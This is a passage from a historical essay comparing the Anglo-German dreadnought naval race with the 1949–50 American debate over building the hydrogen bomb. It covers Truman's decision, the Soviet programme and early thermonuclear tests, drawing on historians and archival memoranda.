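Funding its recovery led Britain into a political crisis. Naval spending passed £40 million in 1910–11. To pay for both ships and pensions, Lloyd George raised taxes on high incomes, inheritance and land, and the richest tenth of the population bore three-quarters of the increase. The House of Lords rejected his budget by 350 votes to 75. It passed only after a general election in which the Liberals lost their majority and came to depend on Irish and Labour members.

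Germany had more trouble finding the money. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, failed to get his tax reform through the Reichstag in June 1909 and resigned. In May, Tirpitz had all but admitted to a colleague that Germany had lost the race, though he kept building. Bönker thinks clear-headed people in both countries could see the result almost as soon as the race began. The scare therefore supports the view that a leader with enough capacity can replace a stock it has lost. But the British government needed a false alarm to use that capacity fully, and it had to be willing to fight the House of Lords over how to pay for the ships.

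Britain and Germany also discussed naval limits but did not agree on any. In March 1909 Grey proposed letting each country's naval attaché inspect the other's shipyards. Tirpitz refused because he wanted to hide the size and quality of his new designs, although he was willing to reveal how many ships he was building. By the end of the year he was offering Britain a ratio of 3 to 2, but the Admiralty wanted 16 to 10.

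Sondhaus believes Britain and Germany could have closed such a small gap if numbers had been the only problem. Germany also wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which Britain would not give. Bönker says the talks never had a chance because neither side would accept a disadvantage. In both accounts, the two governments were arguing about how many of the new ships to build, and by then nobody was proposing to do without them.

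### Brooks's case for one more conventional class

John Brooks claims in *Dreadnought* that another class of the old type would have kept Britain safe and postponed the next stage of the race. The building dates allow a rough test of the first claim.

The worst case for Brooks is that Germany would have begun its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907 even without a British example. Britain could have seen them coming, because the Reichstag voted the money in public. If Britain had waited until January 1908 to begin a large group of its own, and each ship had taken 27 months, they would have been ready in April 1910. Only Germany would have had dreadnoughts for about six months before then, with three in service by the end of that period. Britain would have faced those three with about fifty older battleships. This would have been uncomfortable, and the press would have panicked, but it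 is hard to see how Germany could have used three dreadnoughts to win a war in six months.

The estimate makes Brooks's case look stronger than it is in one respect. When Britain laid eight keels in 1909–10, its firms had been making turrets and large turbines for such ships for more than three years. Without that experience, they probably could not have managed eight in 1908, but even four would have overtaken Germany's three.

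Ross (2010) points out in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* that the older policy of waiting worked only if the navy could judge the merits of a foreign improvement in time. In 1909 the Admiralty overestimated German shipbuilding by a wide margin. An underestimate of the same size would have left Britain waiting too long.

Ross objects that Brooks hardly mentions the battlecruisers, for which the *Dreadnought* prepared the way, and that the navy would have learned nothing from building more *Lord Nelsons*. The navy did learn a great deal from the *Dreadnought*. But Ross is explaining why Fisher's choice made sense for him, while Brooks is asking whether it was good for Britain.

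Brooks's second claim, about postponing the race, is weaker than his first. Building one more conventional class would have delayed the dreadnought race, perhaps by two or three years, but it would not have stopped Germany from laying three keels a year or removed the political pressure for four. Britain would have had the advantage of facing that pressure with its older fleet still at full value. But it would have given up the roughly twenty-month head start between its first keel and Germany's, along with whatever setbacks the delay and the canal caused Germany.

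The case for moving first would be stronger if Britain had kept up Cawdor's four ships a year and used the head start to build a commanding lead. Instead, it used much of the head start to cut naval spending. Fisher could not control later governments, but he could have foreseen the cuts because he had promised savings himself.

### What the older battleships were still worth

By March 1909 the *Daily Mail* was telling its readers that "only dreadnoughts count", but the comparison of the world's fleets that Parliament ordered that May still included older battleships. According to Hansard (1909), it left out those launched more than 20 years earlier and listed the rest simply as battleships, with no separate heading for dreadnoughts. Tirpitz also counted the older ships, at least when doing so helped his case. In November 1909 he argued that Britain could accept his proposed ratio because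 its many pre-dreadnoughts would preserve its two-power standard.

The *Dreadnought* could fire as many heavy guns to one side as two of the older ships combined. In practice, each older ship was worth less than half a *Dreadnought*, because it was slower and because two ships firing at the same target would have confused each other's aim.

At the end of 1908, Britain and Germany were nearly level in new ships begun, but Britain still had a 3 to 2 advantage overall if an older battleship was worth at least a quarter of a new one. A year later, almost any value above zero was enough to give Britain that advantage. Many of the new ships were also still on the slipways. Pre-dreadnoughts made up most of both fleets until about 1910, and a war in those years would have depended heavily on them.

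Fisher thought Germany's pre-dreadnought battleships were worth less than Britain's. He told the king that half the German battle fleet was only about equal to British armoured cruisers, because its guns were too weak. He was trying to win an argument, but if he was even partly right, the *Dreadnought* devalued the British fleet more than the German one.

These ships also had a useful life of 20 to 25 years, so a battleship launched in 1895 would have needed replacing by about 1920 at the latest, even without the *Dreadnought*. Britain lost some years of first-line service from each ship, and it had more of these ships than any other country. The loss was greatest for the newest, the two *Lord Nelsons*, which were already second-rate when they entered service.

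In 1915 Britain sent pre-dreadnoughts to bombard the Turkish forts at the Dardanelles because it was unwilling to risk many of its best ships there. At Jutland in 1916, the one great battle between the British and German fleets, Germany was short of dreadnoughts and brought six pre-dreadnoughts as well. They slowed its line, and one sank. Britain had enough dreadnoughts to leave its pre-dreadnoughts behind.

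## The argument over the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

Officials and scientists argued over the hydrogen bomb in secret before the government made its decision, whereas the public argument over the *Dreadnought* began after the Admiralty had made its choice. The participants' memoranda, written between October 1949 and January 1950, show which premises each of them accepted. Most agreed that the Soviet Union could build the bomb too. They disagreed much more about how much that would harm a country with a large stock of atomic bombs.

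Lewis Strauss started the argument on 5 October, twelve days after the White House announced the Soviet test. He urged the other members of the Atomic Energy Commission to commit as much talent and money to the Super, if necessary, as the country had spent on the first atomic bombs. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quotes him in The New York Review of Books (1982) as calling this "the way to stay ahead". Senator Brien McMahon and the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon took up the cause and by mid-October were lobbying the Pentagon. Strauss also asked for the opinion of the General Advisory Committee (GAC), which advised against his proposal.

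### The advisers' report

The GAC wanted the United States to expand its work on atomic bombs. In the report of 30 October, Oppenheimer and the other advisers said they were not satisfied that the country was producing as much bomb material as it could or should. They asked the Commission to study new plants and the use of low-grade ores, and not to dismiss any project merely because it was expensive. They also wanted more work on bombs for battlefield use. They recommended new reactors, partly to make tritium for "boosted" bombs, which are fission bombs with a little deuterium and tritium in the core to make the explosion more powerful. The majority added that nobody should see these reactors as a step towards the Super.

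All eight advisers present opposed an all-out effort on the Super. They expected a bomb carried by aircraft to devastate hundreds of square miles, so it could not be used to destroy only military targets. They could not tell whether it would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs. A smaller version was possible in principle, but they saw no chance that it would be an economical alternative to the country's existing bombs.

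Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed an annex saying that nobody should ever produce a Super. They thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, and they warned that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They believed the United States could set an example by holding back, which would limit how destructive wars became. They were less consistent about how long the United States should hold back. The annex says "never", but also that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the bomb worked "until the present climate of world opinion changes".

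Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex that condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted an international pledge, and they wanted the president to say publicly that starting such a programme was wrong. The main report describes their position as conditional on the Soviet response.

The two annexes therefore differed most over what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) concludes that Oppenheimer and Conant opposed the Super even if the Soviets were to build it, while Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would then have to build one. The majority would not have built the weapon even to match a rival, whereas Fermi's view was close to Sir Baldwin Walker's old rule for the Royal Navy.

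Several of the scientists had changed their minds before. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war but opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging the government to pursue it, and Oppenheimer and Conant also backed the Commission's modest programme, despite some doubts. Strauss used this history against them, reminding Truman that a panel including some of the same advisers had in 1945 called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects to study. But the 1945 panel was recommending research, while the GAC in 1949 was responding to a proposal for a crash programme.

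### Estimates without a design

Nearly everyone in the debate estimated how long the bomb would take, though nobody had a workable design. The GAC gave better than even odds of success within five years. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the five commissioners put the probable minimum at three years. Strauss thought it might take about two. In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon expected results by early 1952 and accused the opponents of quoting longer estimates to reduce urgency.

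None of these estimates could have had much evidence behind them. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) describes two problems that the laboratory still had to solve that summer. It had to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, then find out whether the burning would spread along a cylinder of pure deuterium. It also did not know how much tritium this would take. In August 1950, seven months after Truman's decision, the laboratory could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible".

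Opponents of the Super treated this uncertainty as a reason not to reorganise the whole weapons programme around the bomb, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw it as a reason to hurry. In their memorandum of 23 November, they called it an "imperative necessity" to learn whether a thermonuclear explosion was possible, because plans for defence and retaliation depended on the answer. Teller similarly told McMahon that nobody could judge the weapon's military importance without knowing more about it.

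This was reasonable for theory and calculation, and the advisers did not object to theoretical work. But they had also warned that only a full test would settle whether the bomb would work, and other countries would learn from a test that it was possible. To find out for certain whether the Soviet Union could build a Super, the United States would have to give the Soviets some help.

### What the Soviet Union would do

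The GAC's majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. This was the weakest part of their case, because American experts had just badly misjudged the first Soviet atomic bomb. McMahon pointed out that some of the advisers had correctly predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would soon build an atomic bomb on its own, and asked why they now expected the Soviets to be slow.

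The commissioners were less optimistic than the GAC. They said that Soviet scientists knew the ideas behind the Super and could probably build one in about the same time as the United States. Strauss thought a Soviet project might already be well advanced if it had started some years earlier. The Joint Chiefs said only that the bomb "may" be within Soviet capability. All of them reasoned from what Soviet scientists could do, and none cited direct evidence of a Soviet programme, although such a programme did exist.

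McMahon also gave a reason to expect the Soviet Union to want the Super more than the United States did. If Soviet leaders believed they could not match American atomic bomb production, he wrote, they would logically try to get ahead in thermonuclear bombs. His reasoning resembles the replacement effect in economics. It is a good argument for expecting a Soviet effort, and it does not depend on guesses about Soviet morality. Strauss relied partly on such a guess when he told Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

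The advisers hoped that American restraint would encourage Soviet restraint. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant about this and could not understand why they believed it. Bundy, who generally thought Oppenheimer had the better judgement on nuclear matters, says that neither adviser ever gave a solid reason. Teller had rejected the idea in October 1945, when he told Fermi that if the bomb was possible, the most anyone could do was delay it by some years.

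The opponents of the hydrogen bomb did not need the Soviet Union to follow the American example. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York explains that they regarded American restraint as a precondition for persuading others. They also thought the United States could safely risk being wrong because it would still have its atomic bombs, so their case depended on what those bombs could do.

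### Whether atomic bombs were enough

The GAC's majority wrote that if the Soviet Union used a Super against the United States, reprisals with the existing stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". Lilienthal agreed that the difference in damage was not significant. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, doubted that the Super would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviets had it. All five commissioners accepted that a Super programme might not enable the United States to destroy a much larger area by 1956 than it could by continuing to make fission bombs.

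One reason was that few Soviet targets were large enough to need such a weapon. McMahon reported his opponents' figures as about 120 square miles for Moscow and 110 for Leningrad. He estimated that it would take 23 atomic bombs to match a Super that destroyed 150 square miles, or about 6.5 square miles per bomb. At that rate, 18 or 19 atomic bombs would cover Moscow and 17 would cover Leningrad, so two Supers would have saved the United States about 35 atomic bombs. Around smaller cities, much of the area a Super destroyed would have been open country.

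McMahon accused the GAC of contradicting itself. He asked why it singled out the Super for special objection if the bomb could do no more than existing weapons, and how the bomb's military value could be doubtful if it was a wholly new kind of weapon. The advisers could answer that a bomb can be far more destructive than a war requires, and that the extra destruction then falls mainly on civilians. McMahon had a stronger point when he asked why it was worse to burn a thousand square miles with one bomb than with 143 smaller ones, because the GAC had just recommended making more of the smaller bombs.

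McMahon's best military argument was that a surprise attack with Supers might leave the victim little to retaliate with. An enemy with half a dozen of them could use them on the largest industrial areas, which would free hundreds of atomic bombs for air and naval bases, and the attack would be over in hours or days. A Super could also miss its target by ten miles and still destroy it. The GAC had assumed that the American stock of atomic bombs would survive to be used in reprisal, and McMahon questioned that assumption.

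A full answer would have required estimates of how many American bombers and bombs would survive a Soviet attack with Supers and one without them, but the memoranda contain no such estimates. The Joint Chiefs called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" but did not explain how it would let the Soviet Union win a war or force concessions. They did give reasons for wanting the weapon, including its possible value as a deterrent and its more efficient use of uranium ore at very large yields. General Vandenberg of the air force told McMahon's committee that the hydrogen bomb would become the main weapon of the American bomber force.

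Secrecy made it difficult for anyone else to judge whether the American stock of atomic bombs was large enough to make a Soviet Super tolerable. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, could not, because he never knew how many bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, and never asked. Gordon Dean, who disagreed with Lilienthal, thought this kind of ignorance was a reason not to renounce the hydrogen bomb. He wanted a considered judgement of its military and psychological value first, and suggested that a weapon able to destroy Moscow by itself might make Soviet leaders postpone a war.

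### The more exposed country

The Super also threatened American cities, and some people thought the United States had more to lose from it than the Soviet Union did. The GAC came close to saying so in October when it noted that a ship or submarine could deliver a bomb of almost any size, whereas an aircraft could carry only a limited load. But it did not compare American targets with Soviet ones.

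In November, the commissioners included in their list of agreed premises the possibility that delivery by ship would make the United States "more vulnerable than Russia". They did not explain why, but many of the largest American cities are ports. Lilienthal, Dean and Smyth each attached a personal statement, but none of them returned to the point.

McMahon wanted to build the bomb, but he also described most vividly the danger it posed to American cities. He called these densely populated cities "made-to-order" for an explosive that could level hundreds of square miles, and conceded that "ours are the cities most threatened by the super". He imagined a merchant ship under the Dominican flag bringing a Soviet bomb into New York harbour.

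Oppenheimer gave the clearest account of American vulnerability as a reason for restraint, but only in 1954, when he testified at his security hearing. He said the advisers had wanted to avoid a thermonuclear race even if the United States could get a couple of years ahead, because the country was far more vulnerable and far less likely to strike first. Galison and Bernstein caution against relying too heavily on the hearing transcripts. Oppenheimer was defending his loyalty, and a strategic argument would have served him better there than a moral one. Still, the commissioners' premise shows that the idea was at least familiar in 1949.

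The Super would also have reduced the value of the American lead in atomic bombs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), a government study in April 1950 estimated that the Soviet Union would have 20 atomic bombs by the middle of that year and about 200 by 1954. By McMahon's measure, all 20 would have destroyed about 130 square miles, less than a single small Super would have. A country with few atomic bombs could use each of them to ignite a Super and quickly become able to destroy every large American city. The United States would gain much less, because it already had enough atomic bombs to destroy the few very large Soviet cities.

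This loss differed from Britain's in 1906, when the *Dreadnought* made older battleships less useful in a fight. American atomic bombs would remain just as destructive after both sides had the Super, but they would no longer give the United States an advantage.

The exposure of American cities was a strong reason to prefer that neither country have the hydrogen bomb, but it was a reason for the United States not to build one only if American restraint would prevent or delay a Soviet bomb. If the Soviet Union would build one just as fast regardless, New York would be in the same danger whatever Washington decided, except that an American bomb might help deter an attack. McMahon believed this was the case, so the vulnerability of American cities made him more anxious to go ahead.

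### A pledge or an example

The commissioners accepted that if both countries built Supers, the arms race would intensify "in a new way". They also thought the United States could not keep its decision secret, whichever way it decided. New reactors and the movements of famous physicists would reveal a large programme, and too many people knew about the Super for a decision against it to stay hidden.

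Lilienthal thought that going ahead would undo the progress he saw in the administration's policy for peace and convince much of the world that the United States had resigned itself to war. He also feared the effect at home, where people already treated the atomic stockpile as a cheap substitute for other kinds of military strength. Conant, who wanted conscription and larger conventional forces, similarly expected the Super to distract the country from both.

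Strauss replied that a public renunciation would itself do harm. He told Truman that the Soviet government would not believe it, and that reversing it during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent. Smyth thought a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed at full speed. He was probably right about the programme itself, because a large programme is hard to stop once it has reactors, staff and supporters in Congress. Strauss's point applied mainly to a solemn public promise, which Smyth did not want either. Smyth wanted the president to say no for the time being and offer new talks on controlling atomic energy, without tying the decision to any particular Soviet response.

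Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge could work without inspectors, because anyone developing a Super would need to test it and other countries could probably detect the tests. The commissioners also expected to detect a first Soviet test. McMahon agreed that the blast would be hard to miss but had heard that distant instruments could not identify the traces of a fusion reaction. His stronger objection was that the United States had insisted on strict inspection since 1946 and would now be accepting "a mere paper pledge" for an even worse weapon. Nobody turned the idea into a detailed proposal for Truman.

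Some supporters of the Super also favoured negotiation. Dean and Strauss wanted a secret approach to Moscow. McMahon suggested that Truman describe the danger to the United Nations and use public horror to press the Soviet Union to accept international control, while the United States went on building the bomb. Acheson was also considering controls in early November, but according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), Kennan told him on 3 November that the staff had not finished its study and could not yet make recommendations.

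To support his case, Strauss told Truman that the United States had always refused to be less well armed than any other country, and gave the "5:3:3 naval ratio" as an example. He evidently meant the Washington treaty of 1922, which set the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ship tonnage at 5:5:3. The example was odd because the United States had secured that position by agreeing with its rivals to build fewer ships.

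### The Commission and the special committee

In their memorandum of 9 November, all five commissioners accepted the same premises but divided three to two over the Super. They agreed that the bomb would probably work, that the Soviet Union could probably build it about as quickly, and that the United States would need "vigorous action now" to be sure of keeping pace with a determined Soviet effort. Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike still recommended against the Super because they did not think having it would make the country safer. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake the confidence of Western Europe.

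Some of the agreed facts were soon revised. The commissioners had warned that about ten Supers might make the atmosphere dangerously radioactive. By 25 November Strauss was reporting new studies that put the number at many hundreds.

Lilienthal had little political strength left for a fight. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper demanded Lilienthal's resignation in May 1949 for "incredible mismanagement" and questioned the Commission's record in hearings that lasted until late August. Most members of the congressional committee eventually cleared the Commission. Dean, by contrast, had once been McMahon's law partner, though Hewlett and Duncan portray him as drawing his own conclusions.

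On 19 November Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, to advise him. The president's naval aide had suggested giving them a staff of people like Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, but the departments supplied less eminent officials who kept to their own agencies' views. Lilienthal's staff asked what the military would do with the bomb, but the answers came slowly.

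The three men met only twice. Johnson and Lilienthal clashed so badly at the first meeting that Acheson decided to negotiate with each separately. Acheson's advisers all thought the government had to assume that the Soviets were going ahead with a hydrogen bomb. He concluded that the United States must find out whether the bomb was feasible, and he recognised that success would probably lead straight to production.

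To get Johnson's agreement, Acheson removed a paragraph from the draft explicitly leaving the decision about development for later. For Lilienthal, he added a general review of military and foreign policy. Lilienthal had wanted the review to come first, so that it could delay the bomb, but it would take place while work on the bomb continued. He signed the recommendation anyway, but asked to explain his doubts to the president.

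### The meeting of 31 January

The three took their recommendation to Truman as soon as they had agreed on it. In a seven-minute meeting, he cut Lilienthal's explanation short and approved the recommendation without reading the supporting analysis.

In the best-known account of Truman's decision, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". The account comes from R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant on atomic energy, who published his recollections in 1969. Bundy thinks Arneson probably heard about the exchange from Acheson almost immediately afterwards. The story is therefore plausible, but it is second-hand and appeared in print 19 years later. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* repeats it without giving a source.

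Lilienthal, who was in the room, recorded a different reason in his journal. He wrote that Truman said he had no real alternative to going ahead because a senator's remark about the superbomb had stirred up so much talk in Congress and elsewhere. The senator, Edwin Johnson of Colorado, had mentioned the bomb on television on 1 November. In Arneson's version Truman was responding to the Soviet Union, and in Lilienthal's largely to Congress, but he could have given both reasons during the seven-minute meeting.

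### The orders of January and March

Truman's public statement that day made the decision sound like a continuation of existing work. He said the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. Newspapers ignored the cautious wording, and *The New York Times* reported that he had ordered the hydrogen bomb built.

Truman's (1950) written order to Lilienthal asked only whether the weapon was feasible. It also told the Commission not to release any more official information without his approval. *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later memorandum by Foster, the acting defense secretary, adds that the January order also called for work on the bomb's casing and other ordnance, and on ways to carry it to a target, so Truman was already funding more than a feasibility study.

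Under a separate order, the State and Defense departments re-examined American objectives and strategy in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet Super. Lilienthal had asked for this review, and it produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called for a large military build-up. The special committee had considered whether a programme to establish if the Super was feasible would prejudge the decisions to be made after a successful test. It expected a success to add greatly to the pressure for production.

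The pressure to produce hydrogen bombs came well before any test. In February the Joint Chiefs asked for the "all-out development of hydrogen bombs and means for their production and delivery". By then the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March Truman secretly approved a second report from the special committee, now without Lilienthal, who had left the government. The president gave the programme the highest priority and ordered the Commission to prepare to produce the bombs in quantity, although the laboratory still had no working design. In July, according to the Nuclear Museum, Truman asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run a new site to make plutonium and tritium.

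### Why Truman went ahead

Fear of being second is the simplest explanation, and the evidence for it is good. Truman wrote in his memoirs that without international control the United States "had to be ahead of any possible competitors" (quoted in Central College's *Fission or Fusion*, 2019). Memoirs can make a president's policy look more consistent than it was, but Truman had encouraged Strauss to press for an early decision in October, before the public knew about the issue. By 19 January he was telling Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' latest paper on the bomb "made good sense".

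Lilienthal and Smyth also accepted that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, so that premise alone cannot explain Truman's decision. He must also have believed that a Soviet monopoly would be very harmful. He seems to have got this belief from the Joint Chiefs, and there is no sign that he asked anyone to check it against the size of the American atomic stockpile.

Domestic politics made delay risky for Truman. Communists had just won the civil war in China, and in January a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury. McMahon hinted to the White House that Congress would react badly if Truman refused a crash programme. Truman was furious when long newspaper articles about the bomb appeared in mid-January, and he pressed for a decision before a public debate could begin. Bundy thinks any president who renounced the Super would have suffered severe political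 damage if the Soviets had then appeared to have built one.

This explains when Truman decided better than it explains what he decided. Like the Joint Chiefs, members of Congress were worried about the Soviet Union, so their pressure came partly from the same fear of being second. But the pressure meant that this fear could influence Truman whether or not the military argument was sound. Even if he had privately thought that atomic bombs were enough, he would have had to defend that view to the public without being able to say how many the United States had.

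In a 1961 article in *Political Science Quarterly*, the political scientist Warner Schilling explained the decision as a compromise, a way to decide without actually choosing. He argued that Truman took the course that closed off the fewest options and gave most of the participants something they wanted. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs got a programme, Lilienthal got a policy review, and the president put off deciding whether to produce the bomb.

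The January letter and Acheson's bargaining both fit this explanation well. Acheson added and removed paragraphs of the recommendation until two men who could not work together would both sign it. But the options did not stay open for long. Truman approved preparations for production within six weeks, before Los Alamos had shown that the bomb was feasible and before the policy review was complete. The compromise also gave the GAC's majority nothing. Schilling's account therefore explains the cautious form of the January order much better than it explains the outcome.

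Ken Young and Schilling returned to the subject in *Super Bomb* (2019), which draws on Schilling's interviews in the 1950s with more than sixty participants. They trace the conflict to the separate interests of the Commission, Los Alamos, the armed services, the State Department and Congress. They also argue that people used the debate over the Super to fight about whether the United States should rely on bombing cities. The documents of 1949 support this. The GAC recommended battlefield atomic weapons in the same report that rejected the Super, Conant wanted a larger army, and Vandenberg wanted the new bomb for the air force. A person's opinion of strategic bombing probably predicted their position on the Super better than their estimate of Soviet progress did.

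These rivalries help explain why so few people changed their minds when the facts were so uncertain. But officials went on expressing fear of a Soviet Super in secret long after Truman had settled the political question, which suggests that the fear was sincere. When Foster asked to expand the programme, he had no firm information about Soviet progress, but told Acheson and Dean that they could "only assume that the Russians may be as far along as we are".

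## Whether the United States could have waited

In early 1952, the Soviet Union was about three years behind the United States on the hydrogen bomb design that mattered most. Officials in Washington could not have known this, and Foster suggested that the Russians might be as far along as the United States. Since the 1990s, Soviet weapons designers and Russian archives have revealed much more about the Soviet program, making it possible to judge how soon a Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come anyway and how quickly the United States could have answered it.

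### Soviet work before 1950

Spies told Moscow about American work on the Super in 1945. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes how Lavrenti Beria, who ran both the secret police and the nuclear programme, sent an envoy to ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about it. Bohr thought such a bomb was "unreal". Beria's officials did not quite believe him, but they put nearly all their effort into the atomic bomb. In June 1946 a small group of theorists under Yakov Zeldovich began studying fusion.

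Much of the detail came from Klaus Fuchs, who had left Los Alamos in June 1946. In March 1948 he gave a Soviet intelligence officer in London a full description of the Super as the Americans then imagined it. Stalin received a translation in April. On 10 June the Soviet government ordered its bomb laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and set up a second group of theorists under Igor Tamm that included Andrei Sakharov.

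According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, Sakharov had turned down two earlier invitations to work on the atomic bomb because he preferred fundamental physics. Within months of joining Tamm's group, he thought of a bomb built in layers. Vitaly Ginzburg then proposed a solid fuel for it that was much easier to handle than liquid deuterium. Neither man had permission to read Fuchs's papers. Edward Teller had suggested a similar layered bomb in 1946 but lost interest because its power was limited.

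Fuchs's technical help was probably less useful than Americans feared in 1950. The historian David Holloway wrote in 1979–80 that it "would have been misleading rather than helpful", because the early American ideas did not work (quoted in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*). Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, had argued the same in a secret 1952 memorandum. Teller disagreed, with some reason, since the 1948 papers included an idea related to the one that later made the American bomb work. However, Soviet theorists set that idea aside because a simpler method looked good enough.

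The papers had more effect on Soviet politicians. They persuaded Stalin's government that the Americans were making serious progress, which helped start an official Soviet project when the United States had no crash programme.

### How much depended on Truman

Truman's announcement also seems to have hurried the Soviet government. In June 1949 its scientists had recommended further work on the hydrogen bomb, but Beria made no new administrative decisions about it until Truman spoke on 31 January 1950. A Soviet committee took up the subject within four days. On 26 February, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, the government ordered the construction of a one-megaton layered bomb, to be ready in 1954. It also ordered work on a Soviet version of the Super.

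Goncharov concludes that the Soviet decision to build came only after the American one. The dates support this, but they do not show what Beria would have done if Truman had said no. The first Soviet atomic test came only five months before Truman's announcement, and its success freed people for other work. In December 1949, before anyone in Moscow knew what Truman would decide, the bomb laboratory ordered the recruitment of more theorists for the hydrogen bomb. So the announcement probably brought the construction order forward, perhaps by months, but research was already growing.

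Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from developing the hydrogen bomb, and that they would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. He knew the programme from the inside, but in 1949 he was a young theorist who took no part in decisions at that level, so this is an informed opinion rather than a report of what they said.

Another decision, from July 1950, supports him. The laboratory's scientific council discussed a fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, which looked fully competitive with the layered bomb and could be ready fairly soon. The council still refused to let it replace the hydrogen bomb, because fusion offered almost unlimited energy. The Americans had announced their own programme by then, but that reason would have applied whatever they did.

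American intelligence knew almost none of this, and it had predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb poorly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Navy had not expected one until 1965 and the Army not until 1960, while the Air Force had guessed 1952. After that surprise, officials had some reason to assume the worst about the Super. They were right that a Soviet project existed, but they greatly overestimated its progress.

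### The design that failed and the one that worked

Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) explains that the Americans resumed work on the Super in 1949 using theoretical assumptions from 1946. Most of those assumptions soon proved wrong. Hirsch and Mathews's *The H-Bomb* (1990) describes how the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett found in 1950 that the bomb would need far more tritium than Teller's group had supposed. A reactor that made a kilogram of tritium could instead have made enough plutonium for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that, even if the fuel could be lit, the reaction would probably die out.

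Bethe later told Hirsch and Mathews that these calculations could have been done before Truman's decision, since the data were already available. If so, had Truman waited a few months, he would have learned that he was being asked to rush a bomb design that did not work. That might have helped Lilienthal's side, but it might also have ended American interest in the weapon just before somebody found a way to build it.

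In early 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel. Modern hydrogen bombs are based on this design. Bethe thought the Americans had reached it through "a series of accidents", one of which was the choice of device for a test that spring. He did not expect the Soviet Union to take the same path. By November 1952 the Americans were ready to test the new design at full scale, in an experiment called Mike.

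| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | about 10 megatons | two-stage device, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | layered bomb | 400 kilotons | single-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | two-stage device, easily adapted for aircraft |
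| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | first two-stage bomb | 1.6 megatons | dropped from an aircraft |

The last two yields come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). The Soviet bomb of 1955 was designed to yield three megatons, but its makers set it off at about half that to limit fallout and other dangers (Wellerstein, *Sakharov's turning point*, 2014).

### Why August 1953 was not a Soviet Mike

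Four days before the August test, the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, announced that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. In *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990), Bethe estimated that the Soviet Union was three years behind, counting from Mike to the first Soviet test of a corresponding design. He rejected the comparison some people make between Mike and the August test, which gives a gap of less than ten months.

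The Soviet layered bomb did use fusion, but its designers could not make it much more powerful, because ordinary explosives had to set off the whole device and could not do this for a much larger one. In a two-stage bomb, a fission bomb drives the second charge, which can therefore be bigger. This made Mike a step towards bombs of almost any size. Soviet engineers took another year or more to find out how limited their own design was. By mid-1954 they had realised that a layered bomb small enough to deliver would struggle to exceed a megaton at a reasonable cost.

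The Soviet bomb was still a serious weapon. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that it had 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb in a casing of roughly the same size. Mike weighed about 80 tons and had to be kept extremely cold. In late 1953, one could fairly have said that only the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb it could drop. American officials had political reasons to play down the achievement, since admitting a close race would have strengthened those who blamed Oppenheimer for slowing the American programme.

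The United States had King, a fission bomb slightly more powerful than the Soviet device. Bethe had first suggested it as a substitute for the Super, and it became a backup in case the Super failed.

### York's alternative histories

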